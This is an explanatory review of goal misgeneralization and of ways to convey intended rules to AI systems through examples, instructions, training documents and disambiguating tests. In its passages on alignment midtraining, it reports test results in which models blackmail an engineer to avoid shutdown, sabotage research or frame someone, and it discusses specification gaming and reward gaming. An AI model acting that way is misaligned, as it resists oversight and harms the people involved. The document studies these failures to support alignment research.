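The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on varied levels that all had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

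The training levels fit at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall, and move right. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to these estimates. So two parts of the same network had learned different goals, moving right and reaching the wall, and neither was the intended goal of reaching the coin.

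Features other than position can also mislead. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always coincided in training, as they had with the red circles and blue squares. Similarly, a language model rewarded for correct answers learned to search the web whenever it saw an irrelevant tag.

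Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels disambiguated the goal enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports correct behaviour from an agent that never got a reward in a disambiguating level. After ordinary training, the agent kept learning in levels where the coin was not at the end, but without any reward information. It could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were separate, but not which one the developers wanted, so the choice of the coin must have come from the method's bias.

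### Training on the situations that separate the goals

If disambiguating levels are rare, a training method could seek them out. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this using regret, the shortfall from the best possible result:

regret of a policy in a level = highest achievable return − return of that policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it earns, with later rewards usually counting for less. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the largest regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, that any mix of levels could produce. Another part of the training program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

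Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a mouse in a maze earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner may earn 0 in the other 1%, but its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall in average return that training tolerates.

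The adversary is free to pick only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the same policy may have a regret of 1 on those levels. In the basic setting, the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can have zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum then has a regret of at most 0.01 on every mix of levels, including the mix it encounters after training. This second theorem needs no assumption about which wrong goal the agent might learn.

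Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three maze tasks, with the share of disambiguating levels ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Intended goal | Rival goal | Share of disambiguating levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the corner where it usually is | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish it usually lies on | About 1% |
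| Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner task, all the regret-based methods reached the cheese when only 1% of levels were disambiguating, and some did so with fewer. The best combination worked in all three tasks at every share of disambiguating levels above zero. It used an adversary that could edit levels as well as select them, and a program that calculated the best possible return in each level.

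That calculation is rarely possible outside such small mazes. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved so far to estimate the best possible return. This failed badly in the chest task, where the level-editing method did worse with this estimate than standard training. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret for those levels was too low and the adversary didn't favour them.

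An adversary that only reuses levels from the training mix also can't find a disambiguating level if the mix contains none. Editing levels solved this when the edits could move the cheese out of the corner. But the theorem and the experiments both assume the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. These are the unusual cases a developer is least likely to have considered when writing the reward. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary will amplify the mistake.

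### Why watching behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

A developer who can't write down a reward could use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes demonstrations and infers the reward the demonstrator is maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies a basic difficulty: many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal.

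Even a complete record of behaviour can leave the goal ambiguous. Imagine a mouse that always takes the shortest path to cheese in the top-left corner of a maze, and an observer who knows what it would do from every square. The observer still can't tell whether the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese or the corner, because both goals predict the same moves. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. But the difference between cheese and corner matters when a robot that learned from the mouse enters a maze with the cheese somewhere else.

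Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes inferring a reward from behaviour as ill-posed, and lists both this approach and one that prefers the least committal reward. Both preferences are inductive biases and provide no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

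The best answer to this ambiguity is to watch the same goal at work under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider demonstrators who act with some randomness and choose better actions more often. If such a demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), the rewards that fit are:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next states)

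Here λ sets the amount of randomness, and γ is the discount factor, or how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. The function *v* can give each state any number, and every choice of *v* yields a reward that predicts the same behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations for 50 unknowns (40 rewards and 10 values of *v*), which leaves 10 numbers free.

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect any decision. The different conditions serve as disambiguating cases.

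This result depends on knowing the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the assumed factors are wrong, the rewards that fit the demonstrations may not include the true one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes situations where no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, because some variables lie outside their control. For example, a farmer can't change the weather, so the farmer's choices won't show how much they like sunshine. Even when an inferred reward isn't unique, it can still be good enough to train an agent for some new environments.

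### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

People also act against their own goals. Suppose someone chooses café A over café B on 70% of days, and that:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

where *d* is how much better A is for this person and β is how reliably they choose what is better. A rate of 70% means that β*d* is about 0.85. The person may have a mild preference and choose carefully (*d* = 0.85, β = 1) or a strong preference and choose carelessly (*d* = 8.5, β = 0.1). They may even prefer B and tend to choose against their own interest (*d* = −0.85, β = −1). Watching for another year would give a more precise estimate of 70% and nothing else.

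Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the point general. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour *p*(*R*). For any reward whatever, some planner produces that behaviour. In particular, all of these fit:

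- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of the true reward, and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever they want.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these rivals. A short program can produce the behaviour from the true pair of planner and reward by running the planner on the reward. Another short program can produce either of the first two rivals from the behaviour, so neither can be much more complex than the true pair. The reversed pair differs from the true pair only by two changes of sign, so it is about as complex.

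A rival description that is "not much more complex" can still be much less probable. Under the usual formal preference for simplicity, each extra bit of description halves the probability, so ten extra bits make a description about a thousand times less probable. If the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour is to state what they want and how they plan, then each rival has to build on that description and needs a few more bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the shortest description doesn't take this form, because a sensible account of someone's biases contains many details that behaviour doesn't settle, and judgements about what is rational vary between cultures. They present this part as a conjecture, so the question is still open.

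The reply is weaker against the reversed pair, since instructions to maximise and to minimise are about equally long. Reversals matter more when inferring a reward than in science, where simplicity works well even though any theory can be rewritten with two reversals that cancel out. The rewritten theory makes the same predictions, so believing it harms nobody. But a machine that infers a reward discards the planner and acts on the reward alone, so a reversed sign would make it pursue the opposite of the intended goal.

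In practice, people who infer rewards make assumptions about the demonstrator's errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and finds that a few actions often fit several combinations of these. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that a person's errors can give extra information about what they want if the observer models the bias correctly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards that fit, and with enough coverage none of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal.

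These methods are useful, but they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model of the bias or the stated limit comes from outside the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so people must share many of these assumptions.

### What the 2026 lemma proves

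In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem of ambiguous training. Let *U* be the training reward and *Ũ* a rival reward. Training is ambiguous between them if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The rival diverges substantially if, in some other situation, every optimal policy for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*. Their lemma covers training methods that could return any agent that performs optimally throughout training. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, such a method may return an agent that pursues *Ũ* in new situations.

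The proof is that an agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere is optimal throughout training, so the method may return it. The lemma doesn't give the probability that this will happen. Real training also favours some agents over others that do equally well, as it did when it produced agents that moved right instead of finding the coin, and the lemma wouldn't apply to training biased towards the intended goal. It does rule out a guarantee based only on good behaviour in ambiguous training. It no longer applies once training contains a situation in which the two goals require different behaviour and the reward correctly favours one of them.

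Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty, with the example of a developer who trains a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit the training equally well. They lead to different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, the ambiguity becomes specification gaming. A further theorem shows that every optimal agent then learns to reproduce the engineer's judgement, because that earns the reward.

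Minimax-regret training wouldn't help with the subtle errors. An adversary might find code that separates the two goals, but the engineer would have to label that code correctly, and it separates the goals only because the engineer can't label it correctly.

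## Adding instructions, reasons and principles to the examples

Someone who can't label the cases that would distinguish two rules may still be able to say which rule they want. The engineer who misses subtle errors in code, for example, can write that the system should judge the code itself, not predict the engineer's verdict. This instruction covers cases that nobody has labelled or thought of, but adding it to the training data doesn't guarantee that the system learns the intended rule. The clearest evidence on what words contribute comes from experiments that keep the examples the same and change only the accompanying words.

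### Explanations that mention one feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out of several objects. In training, the right object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any one of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature.

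Other agents earned the same rewards but also had to predict short explanations, all of which mentioned the same single feature. In the test they chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though they received no explanations then and the reward had never favoured it over the others. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the explanations changed the agents' internal representations, which made them more likely to choose by the named feature. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same effect in learners that didn't choose their own actions during training.

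In these experiments a program generated an explanation for each situation. A person with a few hundred examples would probably prefer to write one sentence for the whole task.

### One sentence for the whole dataset

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* with an arithmetic dataset, AmbiMath. Each of its 200 training items has the inputs *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 and the answer *y*, so the inputs 13 and 17 have the answer 15. "First number plus 2" and "second number minus 2" both fit every item, but for the inputs 17 and 5 they give 19 and 3 respectively.

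The instruction specifies which number to use but not what to do with it, so the model also needs the examples. The first number is written in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the instruction can identify a number by its position or language.

An obvious approach is to put the instruction in front of every training item. But the answer to 13 and 17 is 15 under both rules, so a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that follows it. Gao and colleagues propose a method called Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), which makes the loss depend on how the model responds to the instruction:

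loss = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

Each *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training answer. *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, with no instruction. *L*₊ is the loss when the prompt begins with the intended instruction ("use the first number"), and *L*₋ is the loss when it begins with the opposite instruction ("use the second number"). Because the formula subtracts *L*₋, the total loss is lower when the opposite instruction makes the training answer less likely. λ weights the two instruction terms, and γ, which was 0.1 in the main experiments, keeps the subtracted term small.

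Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives the answer 15 a probability of 90% in all three cases. The loss is then 0.105 + 0.105 − 0.011, or about 0.20. If the probability after the opposite instruction drops to 50%, the loss falls to 0.14. The model can therefore reduce its loss by treating the two instructions differently, whereas simple prefixing never requires it to distinguish them.

The table shows how often LLaMA 3.1 8B gave the intended answer on disambiguating cases. The columns show which number the developer intended. Except in the last row, the test prompts contained no instruction.

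| Training method | First | Second | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Intended instruction before each item | 54.2% | 51.6% | 56.3% | 36.8% |
| Both instructions in one prompt, marked as right and wrong | 77.9% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Same three losses as CPS, but with *L*₋ added | 60.0% | 84.2% | 62.1% | 96.3% |
| CPS, with *L*₋ subtracted | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
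| Intended instruction before each item, in training and at test | 76.0% | 81.1% | 57.2% | 76.3% |

The model trained on examples alone favoured the first number, using it in 65.3% of cases. Its average over the four columns was 50% only because each answer matched one rule or the other. Prefixing the instruction during training gave an average of 49.7%, so overall it did nothing to select the intended rule. The average rose to about 73% when the instruction was also present at test, so the model had learned something about using the instruction but hadn't made the rule its default.

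CPS needs both of its instruction terms. Removing either one lowered accuracy in all four columns, in one case to 26.7%. Reworded instructions still gave averages of 90% to 95%. The reason the method works is less clear. On the training items, "second number minus 2" also gives the right answer, so CPS penalises the model for a correct answer that follows the opposite instruction. Gao and colleagues found that CPS quickly pushed the weights in the direction that training on the intended rule would, but they say this doesn't fully explain why the effect lasts when the prompt has no instruction.

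CPS was less accurate on harder tasks. When the two rules were "twice the first number plus 5" and "three times the second number minus 2", CPS reached 61.6%, compared with 10.5% for examples alone. Another test used written medical cases, some of which included an early suggestion of a diagnosis. In training, 70% of these suggestions were right, but at test they were all misleading. The instruction was to treat a suggestion as a hypothesis, not as evidence. Accuracy with misleading suggestions was 37.0% for examples alone, 43.7% with the instruction prefixed and 45.2% with CPS. With 500 test cases, the difference between the last two is too small to show that CPS is better. Even with CPS, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower than on the same cases without the suggestions.

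On a set of real online comments, CPS with a tenth of the training data classified toxicity about as well as ordinary fine-tuning with all of it. The content of the instruction mattered more than its length. A ten-word definition of toxicity worked better than instructions of more than 50 words that covered only a special case, such as stereotypes about a group. The instruction about stereotypes wrongly told the model to treat all other toxicity as acceptable.

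### Instructions that stop a model learning a trait

An instruction in the training data can also have the opposite effect from the one a developer might expect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both, even on unrelated questions. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to the same examples. When they tested this model without the system prompt, it answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

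Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait unsurprising. A model that has just been asked for Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability. Training on those words therefore changes its weights little, and Spanish doesn't become the default, but the model still has to learn the capitals.

The method depends on what the prompt means. Tan and colleagues applied it to the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. A prompt that called the model malicious and another that mentioned subtle errors in its code each prevented most of the broad misbehaviour. A prompt nearly identical to the second, but with no mention of errors, did not, and neither did a meaningless string. The meaning of the prompt may also explain why insecure code caused less misbehaviour when the user's request presented it as material for a security course.

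The same mechanism could partly explain why prefixing failed in AmbiMath. If the instruction already makes the model use the first number, training may do less to make that the default. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores fell when the instruction named the first number or the Chinese one but rose when it named the second number or the English one. Still, a developer who puts the intended rule in every training prompt should test the model without it, unless users' prompts will always contain it too.

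### Principles in earlier training documents

Developers can also train a pretrained model on documents about how it should behave before training it on examples of assistant behaviour. This is called alignment midtraining. The documents look like ordinary articles or reports, not conversations. *Model Spec Midtraining* found that such documents can shape how a model generalises from the later examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) later examined when this works.

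In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, or maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then learned from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. In the other version, 164 examples, or 2%, showed the model choosing against the motive in its documents. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the motive in its documents when the charter and profit favoured different crews.

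| Motive in the documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

With identical ambiguous examples, the documents almost completely determined which rule the model followed, but a few conflicting examples undid this. Baines and colleagues call the effect brittle, but a learner that assumes its examples are correct should respond this way, because the ambiguous examples fit both motives and the other 164 fit only one. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels had much the same effect on the CoinRun agents. The few examples that decide between the rules could be mistakes, so a developer who uses documents to settle what the examples leave open has to make sure that hardly any of the examples are wrong.

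The change didn't show up in conversation, where the model trained on charter documents still described and endorsed the charter about as often after the conflicting examples as before them.

Documents were less effective for rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but five of its seven clauses were enough to answer every example correctly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank further when the documents described these two clauses without worked cases.

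Baines and colleagues also taught models an invented version of Python. Documents described eight rules, and fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. Models followed the other four less often after fine-tuning than before. One possible reason is that hundreds of programs that don't use a rule look like evidence against it, much as three Dalmatians given as examples of a new word suggest that the word doesn't cover other dogs.

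The type of later training also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points when the ambiguous examples were demonstrations, but by only 8 points when the model learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these conditions had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

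### Documents about well-behaved AI

In the trading experiments, the documents had a clear rule to convey. Developers also hope that documents can give a model a generally good character, and the results on this vary more. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added accounts of AI systems behaving well in risky situations to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. When asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the models chose the bad one 9% of the time, down from 45%. The accounts described situations like those in the questions, which would have made the test easier, but bad choices also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions with no matching accounts.

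OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a larger version of this experiment, with 230,000 of the same documents and a model about the size of o4-mini. On the original questions, the model trained on good AI behaviour still did best and the one trained on bad AI behaviour did worst, though the differences were smaller. In most tests that used ordinary conversations, the two models scored about the same. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly from each other or from those of a model without the extra documents.

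Anthropic had better results with documents about its model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. In a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

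The three studies differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Documents | Training after the documents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems facing a good and a bad option | General assistant training, including safety examples | Bad choices were 9%, compared with 34% without the documents |
| OpenAI | Part of the same set | Reasoning training on maths, code and questions, with no safety training | No significant difference on agent tests |
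| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | General chat examples | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

The OpenAI result shows that success on questions close to the documents is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. It doesn't show that documents about principles fail, because OpenAI's documents were mostly accounts of what some AI system did, and OpenAI lists knowledge of a model's own specification among the alternatives it didn't test. The training that follows may matter too. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training gave the model no examples in which good character affected the reward.

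One odd result in the OpenAI study is that documents about badly behaved AI sometimes made the model behave better than it did with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that documents about either well or badly behaved AI might make AI misbehaviour more salient, so that later training has more to build on.

### The same action with better reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the reasons that accompany an action. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%.

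In another version of the training set, the assistant still resisted every time but was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. The researchers gave the model that wrote these answers extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect people's decisions, then removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

A refusal alone is consistent with many rules. An assistant might refuse because blackmail is wrong, because the scenario looks like a test, or because it never noticed the opportunity. An answer that gives a reason makes some of these explanations much less likely, and the reason also applies to situations without any blackmail. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, since the extra instructions could also have made the answers more careful or more consistent.

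In the most efficient training set, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, as did 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

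The subject of the advice wasn't enough by itself. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the 19% doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from gaming a reward in training environments that encourage it. The reward may favour behaviour that conflicts with a principle in a document, and the trading experiments suggest that even a small amount of contrary training can override the principle.

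### Concepts that are hard to put into words

All these methods assume that someone can describe the intended rule. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to measure how well one language model can convey a concept to another. A model labels texts yes or no according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts but not the prompt, and writes a rule that would produce those labels. The first model then labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the written rule. If *m* and *m*′ are the two sets of labels, the score is their mutual information in bits:

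*I*(*m*; *m*′) = Σ *p*(*m*, *m*′) log₂ [*p*(*m*, *m*′) / (*p*(*m*) *p*(*m*′))]

The sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The score is 0 if one set of labels gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two sets agree on every text and half the labels are yes. With evenly split labels, 62.6% agreement gives a score of about .046.

Spangher and colleagues applied this to 1,270 criteria for judging texts such as jokes, stories and peer reviews, using 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. On 321 criteria, the better models matched the score for simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. On another 884, scores were still rising with the models' ability. On the remaining 65, scores levelled off below that score for simple rules, and GPT-5.6, a much more capable model, didn't reach it on any of them either.

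Criteria about a short passage, such as a joke's set-up and punchline, were more common among the 321 than among the 65. Criteria about identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona or a community's in-jokes, were overrepresented among the 65 but made up only 23% of them. Many of the 65 are clear enough to people. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28.

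A low score doesn't prove that words can't express a concept, because the second model has to infer the rule from examples and may settle on a rule other than the intended one. Giving it 90 labelled texts of the same kind instead of 30 made no difference for the 65 resistant criteria.

### Whether examples add anything to a definition

Spangher and colleagues also added examples to the prompt that the first model used. Over 236 criteria, the average score was .046 bits with only a name and definition and .048 with examples added. This seems to conflict with the large benefit that Tong and colleagues found from examples that identify the intended rule, such as country-city pairs that fit "largest city" but not "capital".

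Part of the reason is that the procedure for choosing examples kept none for 131 of the 236 criteria, so the prompts for those criteria didn't change. But examples did little in other versions of the test too. Adding four random labelled texts for each of 449 criteria raised the score by .005 bits for one of the larger models and .007 for another, and slightly lowered it for several others.

A more important difference is who supplied the labels. In most versions, the model labelled texts according to the definition and then received its own labels as examples. Suppose the office defines messages for accounts as "messages about payments", and the model wrongly takes this to include questions about salaries. A salary question that the office labels "no" would correct the misunderstanding, but the model's own label would be "yes", which would reinforce it. Tong and colleagues provided no definition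 with their pairs, which they had chosen to point to the intended rule.

The score also can't detect this kind of correction, because it measures whether two sets of the model's labels match each other, not whether either matches what a person wants. A good example could bring the model closer to the office's intention without changing the score.

One of the tests avoided both problems because its questions had correct answers. Models had to decide whether a humorous piece was by a particular author, given either six pieces by the author and six by others, or a description of the author's voice that another model had written from the author's work. For the largest models, accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher with the pieces than with the description, less than the 5 points that Spangher and colleagues had set in advance as a meaningful gain. So examples with correct labels can also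 fail to beat a good description by a meaningful margin, at least when nobody has chosen them to rule out a particular misreading.

Earlier comparisons also found that neither demonstration nor language is always the better way to teach. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people who taught by demonstration used similar strategies whether or not they shared the learner's view, but learners had to work out the reason for each action. Teachers who used language could be more precise, but they often named the most valuable objects while forgetting to mention the worthless ones. With artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on harder ones.

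For the office, this suggests writing the definition first and then choosing the few examples from messages where the model is likely to misread that definition. One labelled salary question could change how the model handles all other salary questions, while four more messages that plainly mention a payment would add little.

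## Finding the chosen rule by testing and asking questions

Before the office can choose an example that corrects a misreading, it has to find out how the system has misread the task. It can do this by testing the system on disambiguating cases:

1. List the intended rule and any rival rules that also fit the examples.
2. Find inputs on which these rules give different answers.
3. Give those inputs to the system and see which rule its answers match.
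4. If they match the wrong rule, add the correct answers as new examples and test again on fresh cases.

After its first two examples, the office couldn't tell whether the system had learned "invoice", "outside sender" or "urgent". It can test the system on two non-urgent messages, an internal invoice and an outside message that isn't an invoice. If the system holds back the first and forwards the second, its answers match "outside sender". The office can then label both messages correctly and add them to the examples.

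One answer could match a rule by accident, so it's better to test several cases and count how many answers match each rule, as Si and colleagues did with film and restaurant reviews. It also helps to retest after adding examples, because they don't always change the rule the model follows. One of their GPT-3 models kept sorting reviews by sentiment after eight examples that fit only a punctuation rule. The fourth step also requires a user who knows the correct answers.

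### Tests on which the rules agree

If all the listed rules predict the same answer to a test, that answer can't help the user choose between them. People often pick such tests anyway, as Wason (1960) showed with 29 psychology students in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fit. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

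A student who suspects the rule is "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but it would be yes under both the student's guess and the true rule. Trying 6, 4, 2 also doesn't help, because both rules exclude it. Trying 1, 2, 50 does help, because it fits the true rule but not the guess.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any. The six who were right had tried eight sets on average before announcing, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 hadn't tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* reports that only about 20% of people in later studies succeeded at the first attempt.

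Trying cases that fit one's own guess is sometimes useful, because the right test depends on how the guess is wrong, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. The guess "goes up by two" is too narrow, so only a case outside it can refute it. If the office wants "invoice from outside", the guess "invoice" is too broad, and only a case inside it, such as an internal invoice, can refute it. A user rarely knows which error a guess contains, so it makes sense to test cases both inside and outside it.

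Language models often test their guesses badly too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had 11 model set-ups play a version of the game in which at least four plausible rules fit the opening numbers. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more sets that conflicted with their own guess generally did better. Two prompts adapted from research on people raised average success from 42% to 56%. With one, the model had to build a set opposite to its last one in some respect, and with the other, it had to look for two complementary rules at once.

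Those averages match the results of the six set-ups that reason before they answer. For the other five, the average was about 19% with no extra prompt, 25% with the "opposites" prompt and 13% with the "two rules" prompt. So advice to look for counterexamples may help only models that can work out what a counterexample would be.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with things. A model might see a bat, a skimmer and a tarsier when the hidden rule is "animals". The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games. Models that used a larger share of their tests on examples that fit their own guess tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.78 across models). However, the games were designed to make the first guess too narrow, which favoured tests outside the guess.

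### Which question to ask next

Some disambiguating cases are more useful than others. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, makes this precise. If the possible rules have probabilities *pᵢ*, their entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Eight equally likely rules have an entropy of 3 bits. The expected information from a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. When each rule fully determines the answer, this equals the entropy of the predicted answer. For a yes/no question, if the rules that predict "yes" have a total probability of *p*:

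expected information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when all the rules agree. The best yes/no question therefore splits the remaining probability in half. Since no such question can give more than 1 bit on average, it takes at least three questions to identify one of eight equally likely rules.

The office can reach that minimum. Suppose its learner considers only "and" rules and has seen one example, an urgent invoice from outside that it should forward (111 = yes). Eight "and" rules fit, because each of the three features may be required or irrelevant. If the eight rules are equally likely, the possible next questions compare as follows.

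| Message (invoice, outside, urgent) | Rules that predict yes | Expected information | Rules left after yes | Rules left after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 bit | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 of 8 | 0.81 bits | 2 | 6 |
| 000 | 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits | 1 | 7 |
| 111 again | 8 of 8 | 0 bits | 8 | – |

Asking about the message 011 shows whether the rule requires a message to mention an invoice. 101 tests whether it requires an outside sender, and 110 tests whether it requires the urgent flag, so these three questions always identify the rule. If the rules aren't equally likely, a good question divides their total probability evenly, rather than the number of rules. If one rule has a probability of 50%, it's worth asking a question that separates it from all the others.

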